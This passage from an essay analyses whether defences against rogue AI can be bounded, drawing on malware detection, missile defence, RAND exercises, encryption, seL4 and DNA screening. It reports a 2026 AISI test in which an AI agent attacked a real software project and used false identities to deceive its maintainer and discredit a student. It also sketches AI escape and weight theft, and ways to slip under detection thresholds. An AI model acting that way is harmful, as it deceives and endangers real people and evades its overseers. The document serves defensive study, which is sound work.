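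Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, collected about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They trained three published detectors on the first year of apps and tested them month by month on the next two. The three averaged scores of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64, whereas published scores for such detectors had reached 0.99. Part of the gap arose because earlier studies had mixed old and new apps, so the detectors were trained on some apps newer than those they were tested on.

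In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on a year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. At 0.76, for instance, 95% of its alarms could still be correct while it missed more than a third of the malware.

These figures do not measure deliberate evasion alone, because harmless apps change too. They may still understate the problem, because the malware's authors were not trying to evade these particular research detectors and, being human, presumably worked more slowly than an AI system would. However, a detector that loses a quarter of its score in six months still catches a good deal of malware, and an organisation can update it more often than that.

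### Fixed and self-updating envelopes

An attacker that can probe repeatedly can find where a fixed envelope ends and operate outside it. Suppose a rule locks any account that copies more than a certain number of files in an hour, and an intruder knows only that the limit is between 1 and 1,000. It copies 500 files. If nothing happens, it tries 750 next. If the account locks, it switches to another and tries 250. Each try halves the range, so after about ten tries the intruder knows the exact limit and can stay just under it.

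The defender can make the map less useful by choosing a new limit at random every day. This defence is still bounded if people set the range of possible limits beforehand, but an intruder who stays below the lowest possible limit is always safe.

A much larger version of the problem arises with interceptors in orbit. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many interceptors a country needs to hit missiles while their engines are burning. The time available to an interceptor is the missile's burn time minus the "release time" that the defence needs to detect the launch and respond. Suppose the interceptor flies at 6 kilometres per second and the release time is 30 seconds:

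| Missile's burn time | Time available | Interceptor's reach |
|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 150 seconds | 900 km |
| 100 seconds | 70 seconds | 420 km |

The area covered shrinks by a factor of about 4.6, so the defence needs roughly that many times more interceptors. An enemy that knows the assumed burn time can build missiles with a shorter one. The physicist Richard Garwin argued this in 1990, after two advocates of orbiting interceptors sized their system for a Soviet missile that took 600 seconds to release all its warheads. He suggested that the Soviet Union could build missiles with a 100-second burn if it accepted a smaller payload.

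The defender could respond by halving the release time to 15 seconds. Its interceptors would then reach 510 kilometres, and it would need 3.1 times as many of them instead of 4.6 times. But Stein and colleagues warn that 15 seconds leaves practically no time for a decision, and that such a system might fire at peaceful space launches. The attacker's change requires a larger defence and puts pressure on the defender to loosen its limits.

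The other option is to let the defence change itself. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, argue that static rules cannot keep up with attackers who use large language models. They treat attack and defence as two learning loops that respond to each other, and propose defenders whose decisions come from "closed-loop optimization rather than fixed policies". Such a defender might find an intruder on one machine and choose between cutting the machine off and leaving it running to learn what the intruder wants. They would also keep people involved in ambiguous or high-impact cases.

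They offer a framework for designing such systems, which may be the better defence but are hard to call bounded. A system that remembers past attacks, anticipates the next one and revises its own methods is an agent in the full sense. Nobody can check its envelope beforehand because the envelope has not been written yet. The simulator test described earlier, which covered 12,000 combinations of speed, height and other measurements, took about 33 hours. A defence that rewrote its rules every hour would have changed them about 33 times before the test finished.

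An attacker can also mislead a defender that learns. Suppose the system raises an alarm when an account copies more than twice as many files in a day as it did on an average day the week before. An intruder who starts at 20 files a day and doubles the number every week never sets off the alarm, and after ten weeks is copying 20,480 files a day. The intruder's own copying raises the limit each week, whereas a fixed limit would have capped the number of files it could copy in a day without setting off the alarm.

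### Updates that people approve

Most security teams and armed forces already take a middle course, in which the rules stay fixed between updates and people approve each update. The rules are always known in advance, though only until the next version. The cost is delay, and a simple model shows when the delay matters. Let A be the time an attacker needs to find a way round the current version, and let D be the time the defender then needs to notice, write a correction, test it, approve it and distribute it. If the two sides keep taking turns,

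share of the time that the defence holds = A / (A + D)

| Attacker's time (A) | Defender's time (D) | Share of the time that the defence holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months | 80% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 30 days | 3% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 4% |

The model is crude. It makes the defence look stronger by assuming that the defender always notices, and weaker by assuming that a way round one defence makes the whole attack succeed. But it shows that an update cycle fast enough for missile defence can be nearly useless against an attacker that adapts in a day.

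A delayed fix can be deadly even when the attacker isn't adapting. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (U.S. General Accounting Office, 1992) traced the failure to a small timing error that grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for about 100 hours. Israel had reported the effect two weeks earlier. The Army had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

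In that case much of the delay came from distribution, and human approval will often be a small part of D. If testing takes 33 hours and approval takes three, removing the approval step saves only about 8% of the total. Skipping the tests saves far more time but is more dangerous. The New Atlantis's essayist, despite his faith in software, concedes that a revision immediately returns a program to its "pre-release condition". In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to the rules its security software uses to detect attacks. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed.

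Even regularly updated detectors miss some malware. Chen, Ding and Wagner also tested detectors that were retrained after analysts labelled a selection of new apps. Their best method missed 9% of the malware, against 14% for the best earlier method, and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of harmless apps. That is much better than a detector that has not been updated for six months. But an attacker who can easily try again will quickly find malware that the updated detector misses.

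A defender can shorten the delay while keeping some limits by requiring human approval only for some changes. An update that adds a file to a list of known malware changes what the program recognises, but the program can still only quarantine files. People could let such updates through after automatic tests but require their own approval for anything that gives the program new powers or new places to act. A faulty or malicious update that passed the tests could quarantine the wrong files, perhaps a great many, but could do nothing else.

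Engineers could go further and let a defender narrow its own authority immediately, for instance by dropping a type of target after repeated false alarms, but require a person to widen it again. This is safer for bystanders than the reverse. But an attacker who learned of the rule could deliberately set off false alarms until the defender dropped the type of target that the attacker meant to use.

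## Attacks that move between computers, people and physical systems

An intruder blocked by a network filter can keep changing its program until something works, or phone an employee instead. An anti-ship missile has to reach the ship through the air, even though its makers may have used spies, banks and factories to produce it. A ship's Phalanx gun can therefore watch one small volume of air and still face every missile that is about to hit. Navies can use separate equipment against torpedoes, mines and sabotage because a missile cannot become a torpedo in flight.

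Suppose a rogue AI wants a warehouse door opened. It might break into the computer that controls the lock, tell the guard a plausible story, pay someone who has a key, or take over a robot inside, if there is one. These routes run through computers, people, money and physical machinery, and a defender who guards only the lock's software covers one of the four. The attacker can also combine routes, for instance by using a stolen email account to make its story to the guard more convincing.

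### Test runs that reached real people

In July 2026 an AI agent in one of AISI's tests moved from attacking a simulated network to deceiving real people, although nobody had asked it to. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It did 122 runs using seven models, and in each run an agent had to find a protected piece of data.

The conditions were permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic confirmed both points for its own model in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within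 the rules.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the agent first failed with the methods the exercise intended, then wrongly concluded that a real open-source project belonged to the simulated target. It submitted malicious code to the project, and when the maintainer objected, it created false identities to press for approval, which the maintainer refused.

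AISI found no resulting harm to anyone. No agent tried to break out of the test environment, so in that sense the barrier around AISI's own systems held. But the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

A student with no connection to AISI stopped the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, of the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent used another false account to try to discredit him. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Software monitoring AISI's network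 could detect odd data transfers, but it could not determine whether a stranger's praise for a piece of code was sincere.

AISI also warns that it saw few events, under unusual conditions, and cannot say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. In October 2026 AISI and Anthropic published separate experiments on this question. Anthropic replayed the record of the incident from a point just before the attack. Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When Anthropic edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be hurt, the figure fell to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

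AISI's results are less encouraging about early warnings. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its own progress to say that the target was a real person, and the attack rate did not fall. AISI's results may differ from Anthropic's because Anthropic replayed the original record, while AISI rebuilt the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which describes the AISI experiments, reports that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

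As a remedy, AISI is adding fine-grained controls over which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. These measures do not depend on the model staying within its limits.

### One weak domain or a row of barriers

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, offer a general argument for why many domains favour the attacker. Their "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough to take over. The second condition makes the theorem true almost by definition, but people can still dispute which domains, if any, are enough. Barten and Martin think an extremely deadly biological weapon might be, but they say it is unclear how strong an attacker would have to be. In a table they label speculative, they judge that attackers currently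 have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, and that the balance in physical defence depends on the circumstances.

Suppose that winning any one of five domains is enough, and that defenders hold each domain with a probability of 95%. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The attacker therefore succeeds 23% of the time, even though each group of defenders succeeds in its own domain 95% of the time. A perfect defence of one domain would raise the defenders' overall success rate only from 77% to 81%. To reach 95% overall, they would need to succeed in each domain about 99% of the time.

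The arithmetic is much kinder when an attack has to get past several barriers in succession. Barten and Martin use the "Swiss cheese" model for this, in which each layer of defence has holes but the next layer covers most of them. If there are five barriers and each stops only half of attempts, the share that gets through is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

Five poor barriers can stop more attacks than five good ones if an attacker must get through all of the poor ones but only one of the good ones. A fleet can arrange its missile defences in sequence because the missile stays in the air. An attacker that can move between computers, people and physical systems may be able to bypass a sequence of defences.

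Both calculations assume that failures are independent. The table gives the attacker's chance of success under that assumption and at the two extremes.

| | Any one of five domains is enough (each held 95% of the time) | All five barriers must fail (each stops 50% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures overlap as little as possible | 25% | 0% |
| Failures are independent | 23% | 3% |
| Failures always happen together | 5% | 50% |

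Real failures tend to have causes in common. An attacking system much cleverer than anyone expected would probably do better in all five domains at once. When an attacker needs only one domain, shared causes help the defender, because losing five domains together is no worse than losing one. The 23% is already near the worst case. But if an attacker must get through five barriers in a row and they all share a weakness, as the Patriot batteries near Karbala did, half of attempts succeed. The 3% is therefore optimistic unless the barriers really are different from one another.

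An attacker also benefits from keeping its progress after a failure. If each of five barriers stops half of all attempts, an attacker that must start over after every failure needs 62 tries at individual barriers, on average, to get past all five. One that can retry the same barrier needs an average of ten. The agent in the AISI incident kept its progress, because it could return to the same maintainer under a new name after the maintainer objected.

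Most attacks that cross domains combine the two structures. The malicious code in the AISI incident had to get past the maintainer, and then somebody had to run it, so a single refusal was enough to stop it. But the agent also sent files directly to people and left instructions where it thought other AI systems might carry them out, and the maintainer could do nothing about either. If an attacker has five such routes, each with its own five barriers, its chance of success is

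1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)⁵ ≈ 0.15

One more barrier that stops half of attempts on every route would cut this to about 7%. This is why chokepoints, the steps that every version of an attack must pass through, are useful to defenders.

In Barten and Martin's example of a single-domain victory, an AI escapes during training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. Even this attack takes a computer, a person and a physical weapon, and it fails if defenders can reliably block any one step. The main worry is the speed of the sequence, since defenders have few steps in which to interrupt it.

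The example of a successful defence is also invented. A logistics AI passes its safety checks while hiding its aims, then begins copying itself into partner companies' systems. Separate monitoring of network traffic and computing use detects this, and people isolate the AI in time. The example fairly illustrates layers that fail for different reasons, but it cannot show how often real layers would fail that way.

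Seth Herd, who commented on the essay, thinks such defences could work against AI of roughly human ability but not against AI that plans and invents far better than people. He expects them to give people months or years of extra time. Barten replied that researchers have no consensus on whether attackers or defenders will win, and that people should prepare for either outcome.

### Laws that bind only the defender

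A defender can see an attack move into another domain and still have no right to follow it. Barten and Martin argue that a defensive AI that does what its owners intend would have to obey the law, because its owners would be liable if it did not. A rogue AI can copy itself to servers it has hacked, spend stolen money and manipulate people into helping it. They compare five kinds of organisation that a defensive AI could belong to:

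| Kind of defender | Where it could act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Its clients' systems | Few legal options on anybody else's |
| Police | Its own state's territory | Can act only once someone breaks a law |
| Army | Abroad, under the laws of war | Normally not against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | At home or abroad, in secret | Discovery could also lead to escalation |
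| Sovereign (an AI that performs the functions of a state) | Wherever the constitution allows | The public may not accept it |

These limits partly serve as an engagement envelope, because they set in advance where defenders may act and what can trigger a response. They also leave gaps that an attacker can look for. An AI that gained power entirely by persuasion might never break a law, in which case the police could not act against it. If its owner wanted it to take over, defenders also could not rely on the owner's permission to switch it off.

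The law helps defenders as well as restricting them. They can raise money openly, hire people, speak with public authority and ask governments for help, all of which an AI in hiding would find difficult. After the AISI incident, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. The cleanup was easy partly because AISI owned the runs and wanted them stopped. Barten and Martin don't claim to know whether such advantages outweigh the attacker's freedom.

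### Whom to blame

Attacks that span several domains also make it harder to tell who is attacking. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this in a role-playing exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former U.S. government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, but the third had only one among its twelve members.

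Participants played the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the first half, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

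In the first half, the response that participants wanted depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Necessary partner |

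Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these options as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help contain an AI. A wrong guess would waste time and could also turn the most useful partner into an enemy.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials would want to know in such a crisis, but much weaker evidence of what would work. RAND wrote the scenario, made small changes to it between runs, and invited many of the participants because of their interest in AI. Many participants thought an effective response to AI agents that had spread so far might be nearly impossible, but that conclusion followed largely from the scenario, which put the agents everywhere.

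Attribution can be slow in real incidents too. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 16 October 2026, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that uses the term "control incident" for such events. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a control incident as a significant breach of limits by a highly capable agent that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. The category should help investigators afterwards, but a defender watching the attack may see the same stolen password and copied files whether or not someone directed the agent.

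Evidence of who is attacking may also be spread across several domains. Suppose that one new business contact in 10,000 is a front for a rogue AI, and that an investigator finds three oddities in a contact's payments, network traffic and messages. If each oddity is ten times as common among fronts as among genuine contacts, any one of them alone raises the probability that the contact is a front to only about 0.1%. If the three are independent, together they raise it to about 9%. But a bank, an internet provider and an employer may each hold one of these records, and they may not be allowed to share them.

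### Decisions that no envelope contains

A Phalanx crew can shoot down an incoming missile without knowing who fired it or why, and the government decides afterwards whom to hold responsible. The gun's designers could therefore ignore the enemy's identity and intentions, which is a large part of why the gun is easy to bound.

Participants in the RAND exercise looked for something similar, "no-regret" responses that make sense whoever is to blame. Examples were strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A bounded defence could do some of this. For example, a company could let a program cut off the company's compromised machines without first working out whether a criminal or an AI had got in.

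Even a no-regret response needs authority, and in a crisis that crosses domains that authority is divided. A data centre may belong to one company and the robots it controls to another, and a third may have made the robots abroad. Participants doubted that the U.S. government could switch off only selected systems, or that it knew which ones to switch off first. Some wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, in case an attacker had already taken over the software. Participants in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights, because a switch that stops a rogue robot could also stop other people's robots.

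Engineers could try to write the missing decisions into the defender, with rules such as isolating networks if the attacker is an AI and preparing for war if it is China. The permitted targets and means would then depend on whom the system identified as the attacker during the attack. If it misidentified one attacker in ten, its response in those cases might be the opposite of the right one. The designers could test whether the system followed its rules, but not whether it would recognise an attacker that was trying to look like someone else.

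Participants also asked for rules of engagement against a rogue AI, to be written before any crisis. Such rules would settle some questions of authority in advance, as a captain does by switching on an automatic gun, but people would still have to decide which rules applied. In the second half of the exercise, every group wanted to counterattack, with options ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. A narrow set of pre-approved actions could include isolating the data centre, provided its owner had agreed, but electromagnetic pulse weapons would damage the equipment of people who had nothing to do with the attack.

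## Physical and mathematical limits on an AI attacker

Some defences work even when nobody knows who is attacking. A cap on how much data can leave a building each hour slows a thief, a spy and a rogue AI equally. If there are enough chokepoints for such defences, and no amount of intelligence gets an attacker past them, much of what makes missile defence easy to bound would also apply to defence against rogue AI.

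### RAND's argument from limits

In 2025 Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a RAND report, put forward the hypothesis that people can build reliable safeguards even against a superintelligent attacker. They borrow their method from security engineering, which begins by stating exactly what an attacker can do. In their view a superintelligence is far more capable than any earlier attacker but still has to work within three kinds of limit:

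- Computational complexity: some problems take more steps than any computer could carry out.
- Information theory: an intercepted message may not contain enough information to reveal its meaning, however cleverly someone analyses it.
- The physical world: moving matter takes energy, time and equipment.

Encryption shows how large the first limit can be. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If a computer ran at the temperature of deep space and used only that minimum on each key, trying every key would still take the Sun's entire output for about 250 billion billion years. Under the same assumptions, trying every 128-bit key would take the output of a large power station for about 100 days, although no real computer comes near that efficiency. Quantum computers are one reason to prefer the longer key, since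 they could in principle search 256-bit keys in about as many steps as an ordinary computer needs for 128-bit ones.

General physical limits are much less reassuring, because an attacker might become far more capable before reaching them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about 10¹², and better chips by about 10⁶. But the combined gain of 10¹⁸ is about 2⁶⁰, so if all of it went into guessing keys, a defender could cancel it by adding 60 bits to the key.

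The calculation assumes that the attacker has to guess. Nobody has proved that the common encryption methods have no shortcut. People trust them because skilled people have looked for one for decades and failed, but a superintelligence might look harder. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list physical and complexity limits on superintelligence and caution that many are worst-case bounds. These bounds apply to the hardest version of a problem, and the version an attacker faces may be much easier. For example, no known method is guaranteed to find the shortest route through a million cities in a practical amount of time, but ordinary programs find routes within a few per cent of the shortest.

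In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes the broader claim that complexity theory will keep AI weak, arguing that it leaves out extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. His objection has little bearing on a well-chosen encryption key, because a slightly better guesser still has no realistic chance of finding it. It matters much more for planning, persuasion and finding software flaws, where an attacker does not need a perfect answer.

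Physics also limits how far ahead an AI can predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny uncertainties grow until they swamp the forecast, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that nobody can remove the uncertainty at atomic scale. If an error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. An AI carrying out a long plan would therefore have to keep observing and correcting, which gives defenders more activity to detect. However, people have mounted long, successful attacks with much poorer foresight, so this limit alone offers little protection.

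### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their argument with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, and Alice and Bob add another layer of protection. With the usual engineering reasons filled in, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. AIvan finds the encryption keys on a computer connected to a network. Alice and Bob move the keys offline.
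2. An offline computer still gives off faint radio signals, which a nearby receiver might pick up. Alice and Bob put it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.
3. AIvan becomes able to break today's public-key encryption, as a large quantum computer could. They switch to post-quantum algorithms, which rest on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly even with a quantum computer.
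4. AIvan discovers new mathematics or new physics, and no encryption that depends on a hard problem is safe. They use a one-time pad made from true randomness.

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, that two people share in advance and use once. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, add each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, and start again from A after Z. With the pad JJYJ, the message HOLD becomes QXJM. With the pad LPSI, the message FIRE also becomes QXJM. Every four-letter message has some pad that would produce QXJM, and all pads are equally likely, so someone who intercepts QXJM learns only the message's length. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s, and his proof holds however much computing power the attacker has.

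The guarantee covers only secrecy. If AIvan already knows that the message is HOLD, it can change QXJM to ORPN without knowing the pad, and Bob will read FIRE. To detect this, Alice and Bob would need to add one of the existing checks that a message has not changed. AIvan could also block the message. The pad is also hard to use in practice, since somebody must deliver it safely and it must be as long as the data it protects, so a terabyte of data needs a terabyte of pad. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

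Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy and to raise the chance of detection, so that people can respond. This is a more modest and more believable aim than perfect protection, which they do not claim to offer.

AIvan could also ignore the encryption and persuade Alice to tell it the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", a term for ways round a security system, and argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks discovery. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it. Suppose AIvan has a 10% chance of persuading any one person and needs to persuade three. If they decide independently, its chance of persuading all three is 0.1%. If each person who refuses also has a 50% chance of reporting the attempt, approaching all three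 leads to at least one report about 83% of the time.

These figures are worse for the defender when there are many targets. An attacker that tries 1,000 separate groups of three has a 63% chance of succeeding with at least one. Those attempts would also set off hundreds of alarms, but the alarms help only if the groups share them and somebody understands what they mean.

Messages between two cooperative people are also among the easiest things to protect. Alice and Bob can put their computer in a metal box because nobody else needs to use it. A hospital or a water company has to accept instructions and deliveries from thousands of outsiders, so its narrow defences have to operate without stopping that work.

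### Software that comes with a proof

Computer security depends heavily on software flaws, and mathematical proof can rule out some kinds completely. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers have proved that its code does only what its specification allows. Such a proof permanently removes an edge from an attack graph.

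The narrow defence here is the kernel's check on each request. A program can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a permission for it, called a capability. The proofs show that the kernel enforces these permissions, so one program cannot read or change another's data without them. According to seL4's summary, the proofs also rule out whole classes of common error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. If the proofs' assumptions hold, an attacker cannot cause such an error even by sending the kernel a billion strange requests.

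Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, explains that the proofs also remove the need to trust the compiler, which turns readable code into the instructions a processor runs. A separate set of tools proves that the instructions match the code. Not every property has been proved for every type of processor. When Heiser wrote in March, the team expected to finish the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips by the middle of the year.

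seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about the rest:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, which deal directly with the hardware, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have brought the kernel into a proper initial state.
- The hardware behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, such as some network cards, do not overwrite the kernel.
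- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know that this is false, because the proof does not cover timing channels, in which a program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

This last gap has mattered in practice. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to read secret data by exploiting processors that start work before it is known to be needed. Coopersmith (2026), in a mailing-list discussion of Linux kernel flaws, remarks that formal proofs did not defend against either, since processors "did things differently than our models of them assumed". According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, developers are working on protection against timing channels and on a proof for multicore processors.

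Still, a defender gains a lot by replacing millions of lines of code that might contain a fault with a short list of assumptions. People can check 340 lines by hand. A verified kernel also compares well with an interceptor, because engineers know more about what the kernel will do than about what an enemy missile will do.

Such proofs are rare because they take so much labour. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original effort at about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. The proof is roughly 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of code. At the same rate, verifying the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years.

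AI may greatly reduce the work of proving software correct. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on seL4's existing proofs, excluding those used for testing. The model proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, from GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes one proof step at a time, other software repairs mistakes, and a proof checker runs each step and discards dead ends.

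A small, well-tested program checks the proof, so even an unreliable or hostile AI can do this work safely, however general it is. But the program cannot check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. Zhang and colleagues gave their model theorems that experts had already stated, along with the definitions and earlier results it needed. If an AI also wrote the specification, it could leave out an essential property, and the proof would still pass.

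A proof about one component also guarantees little about the rest of the system. In a keynote abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, Anjana Rajan warns that a system can be unpredictable even when each component behaves as proven. A verified kernel will carry out a harmful instruction from any account with permission to give it, so an intruder with a stolen password can still get in. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that every provable defence also needs a precise security assumption, such as a component that the attacker cannot touch, and that nobody yet knows what this assumption should be for AI agents.

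### Limiting how fast data can leave

An AI that wants to run on somebody else's computers has to copy its weights there. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and those of a large model may take up about a terabyte. A defender can cap the rate at which data leaves the place that stores them. The time needed is the size divided by the rate, and a terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits:

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if compressed to a quarter of the size |
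|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The defence only counts bits and does not have to judge whether a file is suspicious, so encryption and disguise don't help the attacker, and it works even if only one transfer in a million is a theft. It also slows the attack. Mandiant's median dwell time of 11 days is far longer than 2.2 hours but much shorter than 93 days, so at the lowest cap defenders have a good chance of discovering the theft before it finishes. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened the security around its models.

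The cap assumes that all outgoing data passes through it and that legitimate work sends out little data. A company that sells access to its model must send out answers. Suppose one server produces 10,000 tokens a second, where a token is a fragment of a word and takes about four bytes. The server then sends out 40,000 bytes a second and would take 289 days to send a terabyte. An AI that controlled 1,000 such servers, and sent a different piece of the weights through each, would need about seven hours. The defender therefore has to either limit total output across all servers, though the limit for a popular service may be too high to slow a thief much, or check separately that the outgoing text really is the model's answers.

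People can also carry data past the cap, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. No such defence can protect weights that a company has published.

Even a perfectly enforced bandwidth cap does not prevent harm that needs little data. A one-megabyte program takes eight seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so from OpenAI's own computers, without needing to move their weights.

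### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some AI attacks could involve biology, and defenders can try to stop these when someone orders the DNA. A model can design a dangerous protein or virus on a computer, but somebody has to make the DNA, and laboratories usually order it from specialised companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, a human expert checks what the customer intends to do with it.

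Safeguards in AI models are a separate barrier, and developers are unsure of them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Synthesis screening does not depend on which model the customer used or on whether the customer is a person.

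Nucleic acid screening assumes that a dangerous sequence resembles one already on the list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this by using openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern and running them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After the developers updated the programs, detection rose to about 97% for the versions that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

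The researchers worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have functioned. If redesigning a protein makes it lose its function, that helps the defender, because an attacker would have to stay fairly close to the original to do harm, and close variants are easier to detect. This constraint is a biological counterpart of the limit on how hard a missile can turn. The 3% that got through screening matter more if an attacker can place many orders or test designs privately on a copy of the screening software.

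The people and companies that carry out screening have done worse than the technical method. In an exercise reported in 2024, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus under simple disguises, and 36 of 38 companies supplied them. The fragments were harmless on their own. The technical method would have easily recognised the virus, so better screening software and stricter practice could have stopped most of these orders.

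The largest weakness of DNA screening is coverage. In most countries no law requires companies to screen orders, and an attacker needs only one company that doesn't. Companies also see their own orders but not one another's. Laboratories can increasingly buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, and those orders can only be checked by the machine itself. Screening can therefore work well everywhere it is used and still leave attackers a way to get DNA.

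### Filtering traffic floods

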